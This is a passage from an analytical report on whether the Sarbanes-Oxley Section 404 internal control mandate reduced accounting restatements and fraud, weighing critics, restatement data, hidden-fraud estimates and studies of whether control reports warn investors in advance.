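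If he is right, routine errors should have become rarer while errors over estimates and complicated contracts persisted or grew. The effect should also have been strongest before 2007, when auditors had to do more of the testing themselves. Cunningham reports that the leading issues in the restatements of 2024 were accounting for debt and equity, revenue recognition and estimates of liabilities, all areas where judgment matters. That fits the first prediction, but these are among the hardest parts of accounting and might top the list even if nobody audited controls. Testing the prediction fairly would require checking whether such errors became more common, relative to routine ones, at companies whose controls auditors examine.

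Work on controls may also have crowded out less work on the accounts than he suggests. Audit firms charged more for the additional work and could hire people to do it, so not all the hours spent on controls were taken from the accounts. But firms cannot quickly train more partners, and most companies close their books at the same time of year, so the claim is most plausible for senior auditors' time in the busy season.

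### A remedy for the wrong failure

Other critics object to how Congress arrived at the law. Roberta Romano, a Yale law professor, called parts of it "quack corporate governance." In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*, Romano (2004) describes it as emergency legislation, passed amid a falling stock market and shortly before midterm elections. In 2002, 20% of the public had much confidence in big business, down from an average of about 29% over the previous five years. The House had passed a bill in April, but the Senate did not act until WorldCom collapsed. Senators then added governance rules late and with little discussion. Reformers had been promoting many of these ideas for years, and some had little or nothing to do with why Enron failed. Romano wanted the rules made optional.

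The law professors Henry Butler and Larry Ribstein went further and called the whole Act a "debacle" in 2006. Ribstein had argued in 2002 that contracts and markets would police fraud more efficiently than new regulation. Critics in this camp also pointed to share prices. The Dow Jones index rose by about 150 points between the WorldCom news and President Bush's speech calling for tougher laws, then fell 179 points on the day of the speech and another 282 the next day, while the bill was before the Senate. Two days of trading in a summer when prices were falling cannot show what investors thought of the bill, let alone of Section 404.

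Romano has better evidence, but it mostly concerns other provisions. She reviewed research on independent audit committees, the ban on consulting by auditors, loans to executives, and the certification of accounts by company officers, but not on the control report or its audit. A rushed law can still work, and banks had already been reporting on their controls for about a decade, so this part of the law was not wholly untried.

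The critics' argument is stronger when they compare the remedy with the frauds that prompted it. At Enron and WorldCom, senior executives falsified the accounts on purpose. Suppose the manufacturer's chief financial officer, worried about missing a profit forecast, orders the controller to record $3 million of repair bills as new machinery. As at WorldCom, the cost now counts against profits over many years instead of one. Every repair bill still has a purchase order, a delivery record and a signed cover sheet. The auditor checks 25 payments, finds nothing wrong with the approvals, and correctly concludes that the approval control works. Accountants call the chief financial officer's action *management override*. If Section 404 mostly improves routine controls, honest mistakes should become rarer, but frauds led by executives should continue, including at companies with clean control reports.

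Vo blames the choice of what to test. Companies can easily document that one employee enters an invoice and another approves it, but they can't easily document that the chief executive is honest, and an employee who tried would risk his or her career. Companies therefore concentrated on control activities and neglected the "tone at the top," even though that was what had failed. Written ethics programs do not solve this, since Enron had one that observers regarded as state of the art. Vo instead proposed having employees collectively rate senior managers' behavior and publishing the results.

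Vo said the reforms had not worked and cited as proof mutual fund abuses, which came to light in 2003, and the backdating of executives' stock options, which emerged in 2005. Neither is a fair test of Section 404, because both practices were long established by the time companies first had to comply, in late 2004.

The PCAOB's current standard also directs auditors to evaluate the controls meant to prevent management override. At the manufacturer, these might include limits on who can change the ledger after year-end and an audit committee review of large manual entries. Internal auditors can also act as a check on executives, as WorldCom's did when they exposed its fraud. A mandate that gives auditors and audit committees more authority could therefore reduce executive fraud even if the cover sheets do not.

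### How defenders reply

Defenders point out that the law let companies choose their controls. Neither Congress nor the SEC required anyone to document 60,000 of them, and in 2005 the SEC criticized managers' "mechanical, and even overly cautious" approach. *The Social Construction of Sarbanes-Oxley* (2007), by law professor Donald Langevoort, attributes the unexpectedly high costs more to how people implemented the Act than to its text.

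Vo argues that this reply counts against the law. The SEC declined to specify how much documentation and testing was enough, so companies did what they could most easily prove they had done. Auditors who feared lawsuits then asked for more. The same thing had happened after the 1977 law. A few years later, the SEC complained that anxious companies had built burdensome systems to be sure of technical compliance, and urged them to go beyond "nominal gestures." If a vague duty backed by penalties produced too much paperwork both times, lawmakers should expect that reaction, and saying that the text did not demand it is a weak defense.

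The 2007 auditing standard is a stronger answer to the complaint about volume, because it let auditors concentrate on the largest risks and so gave companies less reason to document everything. Vo's examples predate the standard. Cunningham acknowledges that it was meant to be more risk-based but objects that the audit of controls still has nearly the same standing as the audit of the accounts. A focus on the largest risks also does not ensure that anyone examines the character of senior managers, which was Vo's main concern.

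Records can also change how people behave. The manufacturer discovered that its finance director had no deputy only because two cover sheets lacked signatures. If the director had approved payments without signing anything, the gap could have lasted for years. A signature also identifies someone who will have to explain a bad payment later. Writing down a process can make staff question it, according to the Deloitte consultants Stephen Wagner and Lee Dittmar. In an interview in Computerworld's *The real value in Sarbanes-Oxley*, they said the Act made companies look at their own processes and ask, "I wonder why I do that." Deloitte sold compliance services, but the mechanism is plausible and fits the survey in which internal auditors reported bringing back basic checks that had lapsed.

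The 22 experienced directors of US companies interviewed for *The effectiveness of SOX regulation* (Cohen, Hayes and colleagues, 2013) saw both effects. They thought audit committees had become better monitors, and credited the Act's requirements on financial expertise and internal control. They said having to certify the accounts had made chief executives, and the people reporting to them, take more care. They also described a substantial improvement in the responsibilities and status of internal auditors, the group best placed to notice when managers override controls.

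But the same directors said that audit committees and outside auditors had become formalistic in choosing accounting policies, to protect themselves against lawsuits. Some worried that committees full of financial experts lacked the business sense that accounting judgments require. They also thought boards now focused on the risk of misreporting at the expense of strategy, which extends the crowding-out argument from auditors' time to directors' time. These are 22 people's accounts of their own work, so they can't show how common any of this is. Still, directors had little to gain by calling their own committees formalistic, so that criticism deserves more weight than their praise.

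Boards' audit committees met more than twice as often after the Act as before it, according to *The Effects and Unintended Consequences of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2007), a study of more than 8,000 companies. In *Corporate Governance in the Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Era* (2010), 30 audit managers and partners from three of the four largest audit firms agreed that governance had improved, but said the committee often stayed passive when auditors and management disagreed over an accounting question.

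## Whether accounting errors and fraud fell because of the mandate

Companies filed 1,788 restatements of published accounts in 2006 and 391 in 2025. That fall is consistent with Section 404 having improved controls, but it is unclear how much of it reflects better accounts, and even less clear how much of any improvement Section 404 caused.

The counts all come from Audit Analytics, a widely used database that is now part of the software company Ideagen. Cunningham gave Congress the totals for 2006 and 2024. Audit Analytics' *2021 Financial Restatements* (2022) covers 2020 and 2021, Bloomberg Law's *Company Accounting Error Fixes Return to Pre-SPAC Boom Levels* (2024) covers 2022 and 2023, and Ideagen's *Financial restatements report* covers the most recent counts.

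| Year | Restatements | Note |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 1,788 | The peak |
| 2020 | About 380 | The lowest count in 20 years |
| 2021 | 1,470 | About 340 without blank-check companies |
| 2022 | 458 | |
| 2023 | 430 | |
| 2024 | 479 | Later revised to 477 |
| 2025 | 391 | The second-lowest count |

Most of the fall in restatements came early. The number dropped steeply every year until 2009, held roughly level until 2014, and then fell slightly each year until 2021, according to Accounting Today's *2021 broke downward trend on restatements*. Cunningham told Congress in June 2025 that restatements were rising again and that the pattern suggested the Act had not materially reduced errors. The 18% drop in 2025 weakens the claim that restatements were rising. The claim that the Act had not materially reduced errors fits poorly with a fall of almost three-quarters since 2006.

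Restatements fell partly because there are fewer public companies. More than 10,000 filed annual or quarterly reports with the SEC in 2010, and about 7,300 did in 2020. The share of companies that restate each year is therefore a better measure than the raw count. Audit Analytics found that this share fell from 13.6% in 2006 to 4.8% in 2020. The previous edition of its report, *2020 Financial Restatements* (2021), put the 2006 figure at 17.0%, so the early numbers are not exact. The share fell by about 65% using the newer figure and 72% using the older one, while the raw count fell by roughly 80%.

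Restatements jumped in 2021 mainly because a regulator drew attention to errors already in the accounts of blank-check companies, or SPACs, which raise money on the stock market and then look for a private business to buy. Most had issued warrants, which let the holder buy shares later at a set price, and had recorded them as equity. In April 2021, two SEC officials urged SPACs to reconsider this treatment because many such warrants should count as liabilities, with changes in their value included in profits every quarter. More than 600 warrant restatements followed. Later that year, more than 500 companies also reclassified shares that investors could hand back for cash. Together, these corrections made up 77% of the year's restatements.

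### Two ways to correct a mistake

Suppose the manufacturer reported a profit of $10 million last year and now finds that it left out $600,000 of supplier bills. If the error is material, the company has four days to file a public notice that its old accounts are unreliable, and must then reissue them. This is called a reissuance, or "Big R" restatement. If the error is immaterial to last year's accounts, the company can correct last year's figures in this year's report and explain the change in a footnote. This is called a revision, or "little r" restatement, and needs no separate notice. If the error is small enough, the company can instead correct it in the current year's figures, which doesn't count as a restatement.

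No fixed line separates a material error from an immaterial one. A common rule of thumb is 5% of earnings, according to Virginia Tech's *Andrew Acito Quoted in Wall Street Journal*, so the manufacturer's 6% error looks material. Under SEC guidance, the circumstances also matter, such as whether the error turned a loss into a profit, hid a breach of loan terms, or let the company meet analysts' forecasts. A finance director who wants to avoid the public notice therefore has some room to argue that an error is immaterial.

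Big R restatements fell faster than little r restatements. They were the majority in 2005, but in 2020 there were only 79, about a quarter of the total. Either serious errors had become much rarer or managers had learned to classify them as little r. In January 2022 Lindsay McCord, a senior SEC accountant, publicly asked whether companies were being properly "objective" in choosing between the two, according to Cooley PubCo's *Corp Fin Chief Accountant addresses restatements* (2022). Grant Thornton's *SEC staff issues statement on assessing materiality* reports that SEC staff had also seen written analyses from companies that appeared slanted toward little r.

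Thompson (2023), in *Reporting misstatements as revisions*, checked revisions against the SEC's guidance and the usual benchmarks, and found that 29% met at least one test for a material error. These suspect revisions were 15% to 29% more likely at companies with clawback policies, which let a company take back executives' pay after a restatement but usually not after a revision. The effect was clearest where the policy did not require misconduct and where the correction greatly reduced earlier profits. This is good evidence that some managers choose between a restatement and a revision in their own interest.

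The 29% estimate is less certain. An earlier draft, which Thompson described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Firms Conceal Material Misstatements by Reporting Revisions Rather than Restatements?* (2019), put the share at 45%, so the estimate depends on the sample or the tests. In that draft, share prices fell further after suspect revisions than after harmless ones over the whole month, but not in the first three days, so investors seem to have worked out slowly what had happened.

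Relabeling on this scale could not have produced the whole decline. Companies reported 79 reissuances (Big R restatements) and about 246 revisions in 2020. If 29% of the revisions should have been reissuances, the true number of serious corrections was about 150, nearly double the official count. Reissuances had fallen by more than 80% since 2005, so doubling the 2020 figure still leaves a fall of around 60%. Some companies presumably mislabeled errors in 2005 too, which would make the real fall larger.

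*Immaterial Error Corrections and Financial Reporting Reliability* (Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper, 2021) found that companies had been making more corrections of errors too small to be material since about 2004. This increase is hard to count as a success for the mandate, although a defender could say that companies now catch errors while they are small. Companies that made these corrections were more likely to have later errors, both large and small, as well as material weaknesses and critical letters from the SEC, so an immaterial correction is often a symptom of weak accounting.

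### How errors can fall while restatements rise

Many companies that misstate their earnings never restate them, because someone has to find the error and then admit it. In the mid-2000s researchers noticed that some companies had understated executives' pay by backdating stock options, pretending to have granted them on an earlier day when the share price was lower. Because grant dates and share prices are public, outsiders can estimate which companies did it. Curtis, Donelson and Hopkins (2019), in *Revealing Corporate Financial Misreporting*, identified companies that had, with 95% probability, materially misstated their earnings this way. Only 11.5% of them restated, although heavy press coverage had alerted their boards to the problem.

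The companies that did restate had boards that were more independent, and their chief financial officers were less likely to have taken part in the backdating. This makes it harder to treat restatements as a measure of bad accounting, because a company with good oversight may restate more often than one with none.

The number of restatements can be misleading, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose there are 1,000 public companies, and each restates its accounts if someone finds a material error in them.

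| Period | Companies with an error | Share of errors found | Restatements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the mandate | 200 | 20% | 40 |
| Soon after | 120 | 50% | 60 |
| Later, if accounts keep improving | 60 | 50% | 30 |
| Later, if auditors stop looking hard | 120 | 25% | 30 |

Soon after the mandate, errors have fallen by 40% while restatements have risen by half. Outsiders see only the restatements in the last column, which number 30 in both later cases even though accounts have improved in only one of them.

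The surge up to 2006 probably resembles the second row. Coates and Srinivasan report that researchers mostly attribute it to closer scrutiny after the Act. Detection also seems to depend on who the auditor is. According to the PCAOB's *Financial Restatements and Auditor Turnover* (2025), 29% of companies with a Big R restatement between 2005 and 2024 had changed auditors within the previous year, compared with 11% of companies in general. A new auditor may find what the old one missed, though troubled companies also lose auditors more often.

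The long fall after 2006 could match either of the last two rows. The PCAOB relaxed its auditing standard in 2007, just as the count began to drop, so auditors may have found fewer errors because they looked less. In that case, errors should have sat in the accounts for longer before anyone found them. But the average restatement covered 739 days of accounts in 2005 and about 420 days in 2020, according to Audit Analytics, and the number of separate accounting problems in each one fell from 2.46 to 1.52. Coates and Srinivasan add that restatements after the Act involved smaller sums and less central accounts, and were more often honest mistakes.

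On balance, the evidence favors a real fall in errors, not just a fall in the number that auditors found, although the trend is uneven. The average reduction in profits from corrections among companies on the main exchanges rose from $1.7 million in 2019 to $17.6 million in 2020, largely because of a few very big corrections.

### Fraud that nobody finds

Restatements reveal little about fraud. The Center for Audit Quality's *Financial Restatement Trends in the United States* reports that 3% of the 5,793 restatements from 2013 to 2022 involved fraud, or about 17 a year. Among Big R restatements, the share was 7%. The real number of fraud cases must be higher because people try to hide fraud, but nobody can count the cases they hide successfully.

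*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of the auditor Arthur Andersen to estimate how much corporate fraud goes undetected. Andersen audited Enron and about a fifth of large public companies, and it collapsed after Enron did in late 2001. Its clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to check the old accounts carefully. Journalists and investors betting on a fall in share prices were also looking for similar frauds. If Andersen's clients were no more likely to commit fraud than other companies, the extra fraud exposed among them shows how much usually goes unnoticed elsewhere.

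The estimate is one division:

share of fraud detected in normal times = rate exposed at other companies ÷ rate exposed at former Andersen clients

The study compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. It counted only misconduct that began before the end of November 2001, so that the new scrutiny could not have deterred it, and that came to light by the end of 2003. For restatements that went beyond clerical errors, the published figures imply a rate of about 14% at former Andersen clients and 5% elsewhere, a ratio of 0.34. For fraud that auditors exposed, the ratio was 0.29. Combining the two gives a best estimate of 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45), which implies that about two in three frauds stay hidden in ordinary times.

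Between 1998 and 2005, an average of about 3.4% of large companies a year were committing a securities fraud that a shareholder lawsuit later exposed. Dividing by 0.33, the estimated share of fraud that comes to light, puts the total at roughly 10%, with a range of 7% to 14%. The same calculation for accounting violations of any severity gives 41%. Zakolyukina (2018) instead modeled managers' incentives to manipulate earnings and estimated that 10% to 22% of companies misreport each year, according to *Fraud Power Laws*.

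The researchers checked whether Andersen's clients had been more prone to fraud than other companies, and found no sign of it in eight measures of fraud or likely fraud for 1998 to 2000. They also repeated their comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the extra scrutiny had faded, and the difference in detected fraud disappeared. The new auditors must have missed some fraud at Andersen's old clients, so the researchers regard their estimate of hidden fraud as a minimum.

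The study puts less emphasis on a bias in the other direction. An auditor taking over from a disgraced firm may insist on correcting borderline entries that any other auditor would have let pass, which would make ordinary companies appear to be hiding more than they were. The study also included only 21 frauds exposed by auditors. All the "fraud" it counts is alleged, since such cases settle before a court decides whether anyone meant to deceive. The 10% is therefore best read as a rough figure for serious misrepresentation.

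Data on exposed fraud can't show whether the Act reduced fraud. The share of large companies committing fraud that later lawsuits exposed rose to 4.8% in 2000 and 2001 and fell to 2.3% in 2004 and 2005. But fraud tends to rise in stock market booms and fall afterwards, and Section 404 took effect only in late 2004. Dyck and colleagues calculate that the Act would pay for itself if it cut the share of companies starting a fraud by one percentage point. Their estimate of that share has a margin of error of three or four points, so a reduction large enough to justify the law could be too small for their method to detect.

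### Who exposes fraud

If control audits worked directly against fraud, auditors should expose more of it. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large companies between 1996 and 2004. No group accounted for more than a fifth, and employees who spoke up usually suffered for it. In the working paper (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007), the shares were 19% for employees, 16% for industry regulators, 14% each for auditors and the media, and 6% for the SEC.

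The share of detected frauds that auditors exposed rose from 6% before the Act to 24% after it, and the SEC's share rose from 5% to 10%, in the published results that Coates and Srinivasan summarize. Defenders of the Act can fairly credit some part of it for this, but Section 404 cannot have contributed much, because the cases end in 2004, before auditors had completed more than a handful of control audits. Auditors had other reasons to speak up, since Arthur Andersen had just collapsed and they now faced PCAOB inspectors. Their share would also rise if they exposed the same amount of fraud as before while journalists and employees exposed less.

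The other data that could show a trend are the SEC's Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Releases, the notices it publishes when it acts against a company, an executive or an auditor over accounting misconduct. Researchers like these releases because the SEC rarely pursues trivial cases. Dyck and colleagues dated each case by when the misconduct happened, not when the SEC acted. They found that 2.0% of large companies were engaged in such misconduct in 1998 and 1999, rising to 3.5% in 2000 and 2001. The rate never fell below its 1998–99 level in the later years of their series, which runs to 2005.

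But the SEC has never had the budget to pursue every case. It issued about 54 releases a year from 2001 to 2014, when shareholders were filing about 220 class actions a year. After 2002, the median company it pursued was 13 times larger than before, according to a study that Coates and Srinivasan cite. Another study they describe found that small companies were more likely to backdate options, but large ones were more likely to face prosecution for it.

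The latest enforcement figures fell too sharply in one year to reflect a similar fall in accounting fraud, which shows how much they depend on the enforcer. Monetary settlements fell from $907 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2025, according to Cornerstone Research's *SEC Actions Against Accounting and Auditing Firms and PCAOB Enforcement Activity Fall*, and the outgoing SEC chair's team imposed 98% of the 2025 total in its last three weeks. Ho (2026), in *Audit Enforcement Actions Fall Sharply in 2025*, reports that SEC and PCAOB actions against auditors fell by a third, from 58 to 39, as both bodies changed leaders and enforcement philosophy.

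### Clean control reports before the 2008 crisis

Critics often cite the financial crisis as proof that Section 404 failed. For example, Lehman Brothers reported effective controls for the year to November 2007, its auditor agreed, and the bank went bankrupt ten months later.

This counts against the mandate if Lehman's accounts were wrong, but not if they accurately described an unsound business. Suppose a bank owns $100 billion of mortgages and has borrowed $97 billion to buy them. Staff record every loan correctly, check the prices independently and reconcile the accounts on time. The auditor tests all this in December and correctly finds the controls effective. By the following September, mortgage prices have dropped by 5%, and the bank owes more than it owns. The controls were still effective, because their purpose was to ensure that the bank reported its position accurately, even if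 that position was dangerous. Section 404 doesn't require anyone to assess whether a company is taking sensible risks.

Controls over accounts can still reveal something about this kind of trouble, because the danger often lies in hard-to-value assets. If the traders who hold a security also set its price and nobody independent checks it, an auditor should find that reporting weakness. In February 2008 the insurer AIG disclosed that its auditor had found a material weakness in how it valued contracts protecting other firms against losses on mortgage securities. Those contracts helped bring AIG down, and the US government rescued it that September.

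The examiner in Lehman's bankruptcy reported in 2010 that the bank had moved assets off its balance sheet near the end of each quarter, about $50 billion by mid-2008. It did this through deals that it treated as sales, although it had agreed to buy the assets back within days. The auditor maintained that the accounting followed the rules. A test of whether staff had applied Lehman's policy would have found no problem, because they had. The fault was in the policy itself, which senior people had approved, and objecting to it required judging whether the quarter-end figures misled investors. This fits the critics' point about executives better than a complaint about routine controls.

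### What else changed after 2002

Coates and Srinivasan concluded in 2014 that financial reporting appeared to have improved after the Act, but that research on what caused the improvement was weak. The Act covered every large US public company at once, so researchers had no comparable group outside it. The effect of the internal control mandate is also hard to separate from the effects of other changes within a few years of Enron. Chief executives had to certify accounts, stock exchanges tightened their rules on boards, independent directors took control of hiring the auditor, the PCAOB began inspecting audit firms, and the SEC had to review every company's filings at least once every three years. The scandals had also frightened investors and directors.

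The timing makes it especially hard to credit Section 404 with the decline. Managers' use of accruals to adjust profits rose from 1987 until 2002 and then dropped sharply, according to a study by Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) that the review describes. That drop began about two years before the first control audits. Part of it also came from managers switching to changes in the business itself, such as cutting research or discounting goods in December to bring sales forward. Controls over the accounts would not prevent this, because the companies report their profits accurately, but investors still get a flattering picture.

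Audits may have improved because of PCAOB inspections rather than the control mandate. About half of the 1,233 small firms that had audited public companies left the market after the Act, and DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that the firms that left did poorer work than those that stayed, so their former clients got better auditors. That would have raised the quality of accounts even if Congress had never required a control report.

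Coates and Srinivasan were more confident about a few narrower studies, including the one of European companies that came under Section 404 later than American ones. Iliev (2010) compared companies just above and below the $75 million threshold and also found more cautious accounting where the control audit applied. These studies support a causal effect at the companies they cover, but they don't show how much of a nationwide fall in restatements the mandate produced.

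Later evidence supports the first half of the 2014 conclusion, with some qualifications. The share of companies restating their accounts kept falling for six more years, which a brief scare after Enron would not explain. The official count understates errors, given Thompson's suspect revisions and the companies that backdated stock options but never restated. However, nothing suggests that concealment grew fast enough to explain the whole decline.

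Later research has made less progress on causes. The Center for Audit Quality, whose members sell control audits, examined the decade to 2022 and called the effect of regulatory oversight inconclusive, CFO Dive reported. Section 404 was not significantly tightened during the slow decline from 2014 to 2020, so the decline must reflect either gradual learning under the existing rules or some other cause.

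Restatements have also become concentrated among certain groups of companies in recent years, and this is hard to attribute to one rule. Small Nasdaq-listed companies filed 30% of restatements in 2014 and 55% in 2022. Many are exempt from auditor attestation, but many are also young and have few accountants. Clients of two audit firms, Marcum and BF Borgers, account for more than 200 restated annual reports over four years, according to Ideagen's *Annual Report (Form 10-K) Restatements*, and 72% of those were the serious kind. All of those reports had been audited, so the quality of the auditor may have mattered more at these companies than whether the rules also required a report on controls.

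## Whether control reports warn of errors in advance

Congress wanted investors to learn about weak controls before the accounts went wrong. To test whether control reports provide that warning, Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that had restated their accounts because of a control weakness that already existed when they published the wrong figures. The control reports published with those figures should all have disclosed a weakness, but only 32.4% did. The other companies had reported effective controls, and their auditors had agreed. The share that disclosed a weakness also fell over time.

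A later study by the same two researchers and a colleague found a lower figure. Of 659 companies that restated between November 2004 and the end of 2010, 134, or about 20%, had reported a material weakness beforehand. The figure is lower mostly because the sample includes 211 companies that never acknowledged a weakness, even when they restated. Without those, 134 of 448 companies, or 30%, gave a warning, which is close to the earlier result.

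Both figures may slightly understate how well auditors did. PCAOB standards push a company that restates to conclude that its controls were weak all along, and some of those controls may have looked sound to any reasonable auditor at the time. Investors got no warning either way, but part of the shortfall is due to the limits of testing.

More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. The Journal of Accountancy reports that, in the Center for Audit Quality's data on restatements from 2013 to 2022, companies that reported weak controls were more likely to restate than those that reported effective ones, but adverse reports generally came after the company had announced the restatement. The center's *What ten years of restatement trends tell us* (2024) also acknowledges that the accounting problems companies named in their control reports rarely predicted what they later had to correct.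 The center represents audit firms, so it had no reason to exaggerate this finding.

The center adds that companies now catch errors sooner. In 2022, 46% of restatements affected only unaudited quarterly figures. The lack of warning is weaker evidence against control reports in these cases, because each report describes a single day of the year. If the manufacturer's new billing software starts miscounting sales in April and staff correct the figures in October, no year-end report falls between the error and its correction. The previous December's report could have warned investors only if the fault already existed then.

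### Which companies stayed silent

A weakness can go unreported because nobody finds it, the auditor classifies it as a less serious problem, or managers know about it and keep quiet. Rice and Weber could not observe these causes directly, so they compared companies that had reported their weaknesses with companies that had not reported theirs.

Companies that needed to raise money were less likely to report control problems, which fits a motive to keep quiet, since investors and lenders charge more after a bad control report. Larger companies were also less likely to report, as were those that paid their auditors more for non-audit services, perhaps because those auditors had more to lose by upsetting the client. Reporting was more likely where the auditor had put in more effort, which suggests that some companies that reported nothing had problems that hadn't been found. It was also more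 likely at companies that were in poor financial health, had a record of control problems, or had recently changed managers or auditors. New managers take a new look at old procedures and can blame their predecessors for what they find.

Clients of the largest audit firms were less likely to report their weaknesses, but Rice and Weber warn against drawing strong conclusions from this. Suppose a large firm audits two companies with poor controls over revenue. At one, it finds the weakness and the resulting error, so the company publishes correct accounts and doesn't have to restate them. At the other, it misses both. A sample of restatements includes only the second company, so it makes the audit firm look worse than it is.

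Chan, Lee and Seow (2008), in *Why did management and auditors fail to identify ineffective internal controls*, found a similar pattern without starting from restatements. Using the first year of Section 404 reports, they compared 56 companies that disclosed a material weakness only in an amended report with 344 that disclosed one in their original report. The companies that had to amend were more often large, more often clients of a big audit firm, and paid a higher share of their fees for non-audit work. They also had fewer weaknesses to find, and their audit committees met less often. The selection problem partly remains, because companies that needed to restate were also more likely to amend.

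Better controls cannot explain all of the steep fall in adverse opinions after 2005. If controls had improved and auditors had kept looking as hard as before, fewer companies would have had weaknesses, but those that did would have reported them as often as before. Rice and Weber found instead that reporting became rarer among companies known to have weaknesses. In 2015, PCAOB board member Jeanette Franzel asked academics to investigate whether auditors were properly discovering and disclosing all material weaknesses, according to Calvin (2017).

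### Weaknesses that came before fraud

The reports that do disclose a weakness are more informative than this record suggests. In *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud*, Donelson, Ege and McInnis (2015) took 14,093 auditors' opinions on company controls from November 2004 to the end of 2007, of which 1,488 were adverse, and checked whether a fraud came to light at the same company within the next three years. They counted a case as fraud if the claim alleged intent and either shareholders had won a settlement over the accounts or the government had taken enforcement action. That produced 127 cases, 115 of which named the chief executive or the chief financial officer.

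Auditors usually report a control weakness after a fraud is revealed. Donelson and colleagues cite a count by Susan Scholz in which 88% of fraudulent restatements led to such a report. To test whether reports warn of fraud in advance, they included only frauds that became public at least a week after the company filed its control report. The median gap was 464 days, long enough for an investor to have acted on any warning.

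The researchers paired companies that had weaknesses with companies of similar size, complexity and financial health that had none. Fraud later emerged at 2.49% of the companies with weaknesses and 0.92% of the others. Across the full sample, an adverse opinion was associated with a 1.24 percentage point higher chance of a later fraud revelation, compared with an average chance of 1.60%.

Auditors had reported weaknesses before 36 of the 127 frauds, or almost 30%, according to the American Accounting Association's *Much criticized though it has been* (2017), a press release on the published version. This is close to the 32.4% that Rice and Weber found for restatements. Investors got a warning in roughly three cases out of ten in both studies, though the two are often contrasted.

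Executives can override good controls, so it is not obvious why weak controls should be associated with fraud by executives. A weak control may let them falsify the account it covers. For example, the manufacturer's chief financial officer might overstate the value of its inventory because nobody counts it properly. A company-wide weakness, such as too few trained accountants or loose rules about who can alter the ledger, may make fraud easier throughout the company. Or the weakness may do nothing to help the fraud, and careless or dishonest managers may be prone to both weak controls and fraud.

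Donelson and colleagues found the most support for company-wide weaknesses as predictors of fraud, while weaknesses limited to one account or process did not predict it. In 27 cases a fraud was already under way when the auditor reported a weakness, but only five of these involved a reported weakness in the part of the accounts that executives were falsifying. Adverse opinions also did not predict frauds that began later, which the researchers took as evidence against bad managers being the cause of both weak controls and fraud. This evidence is limited because companies that repair their controls often replace their managers too, so the people responsible for the weakness may have left before a new fraud could start.

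This study partly supports critics who say that routine controls cannot stop dishonest executives. Checks on invoices and stock counts seem to reveal little about whether executives are honest, whereas company-wide weaknesses are a warning sign. But auditors seldom reported the weaknesses most directly related to oversight of executives. Across the whole sample, they cited an inadequate audit committee 17 times and an inadequate internal audit department 33 times. The most common company-wide complaint was about the number or training of accounting staff.

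A reported weakness might also predict fraud revelations because it prompts lawyers, journalists and directors to investigate. In that case, companies with weak controls would be caught more often without committing more fraud. The researchers read the first legal complaint in each of the 36 cases, and only three mentioned the reported weakness. They also found that extra audit work in the following year, measured by unusually high fees, did not explain the result.

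As a further check, they compared a score that estimates the likelihood of misstated accounts from signs such as unusual accruals and fast sales growth. The score averaged 1.41 at companies with weaknesses and 0.60 at similar companies without them. This is less convincing evidence of fraud, because weak controls also allow honest mistakes that produce unusual accruals.

In the paired comparison, 35 fraud cases followed an adverse opinion. In 18 of these, the company received a clean opinion before the fraud emerged. Another three companies received a second adverse opinion, and the remaining 14 had no further report before the fraud emerged. Donelson and colleagues suggest that some managers may have done enough to satisfy the auditor without fully repairing the weakness. If so, these companies closely fit the definition of box-ticking. Frauds at the 18 companies also took longer to surface,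 but this is partly to be expected, because a fraud that stays hidden longer leaves more time for another report.

### How much an investor learns from a report

Most restatements can come without warning even if an adverse control report is a useful signal. Suppose that 5% of 10,000 hypothetical companies have a serious error hidden in their accounts, and that control reports disclose a material weakness at 20% of the companies with an error and at 5% of the rest.

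| | Hidden error | No hidden error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse report | 100 | 475 | 575 |
| Clean report | 400 | 9,025 | 9,425 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

An investor wants to know the chance that a company has an error, given the report it received:

after an adverse report: 100 ÷ 575 = about 17%

after a clean report: 400 ÷ 9,425 = about 4.2%

The investor began with a 5% chance of an error. An adverse report more than triples that chance, while a clean report barely lowers it. Researchers could therefore describe the same 10,000 companies correctly and still reach opposite conclusions. Those who start with the 500 errors will find that 80% came with a clean report and conclude that the system failed to warn anyone. If they start with the reports instead, they will find that errors are about four times as common after an adverse report as after a clean one, and conclude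 that the reports work.

The invented figures are close to real ones. About 4.8% of companies restated in 2020, and the 20% in the example matches the share of restating companies that had disclosed a weakness beforehand. Adverse reports make up 5.75% of the total in the example, while the real share of auditors' opinions that were adverse was 5.2% for fiscal 2017, 6.7% for 2018 and 6.3% for 2019, according to Audit Analytics (2020).

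Many of the 475 companies with an adverse report and no error have a real weakness that hasn't led to an error yet, so their reports are not false alarms. An investor therefore learns more about the risk of future errors from an adverse report than the 17% suggests.

Clean reports are the larger problem, because almost every company gets one and, at the detection rates researchers have found, they are weak evidence that the accounts are sound. If auditors caught most of the weaknesses behind errors, so that reports flagged 80% of the companies with hidden errors instead of 20%, and everything else stayed the same, the chance of an error after a clean report would fall from 4.2% to 1.1%. Investors could then treat a clean report as good evidence.

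### Penalties for companies that disclosed first

Managers have less reason to disclose a weakness if doing so worsens the consequences of a later restatement. Rice, Weber and Wu (2015), in *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, compared those consequences for the 134 restating companies that had disclosed a weakness in advance and the 525 that had not. If regulators and courts enforced the duty to disclose, the companies that had not disclosed should have fared worse. The researchers found no evidence that they did, and on most measures the companies that had disclosed fared worse.

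| What followed the restatement | How much more likely at companies that had disclosed first |
|---|---|
| SEC enforcement action | About 6% |
| Shareholder class action | 5% to 10% |
| New chief executive or chief financial officer within a year | 15% to 26% |
| New auditor | 6% to 9% |

These figures come from the American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*. They account for the size of the misstatement, how long it lasted and how far the share price fell on the news. The pattern also held among cases with signs of deliberate misreporting, where a false control report is hardest to excuse. Rice and colleagues note that the evidence was weaker for SEC action than for the other penalties.

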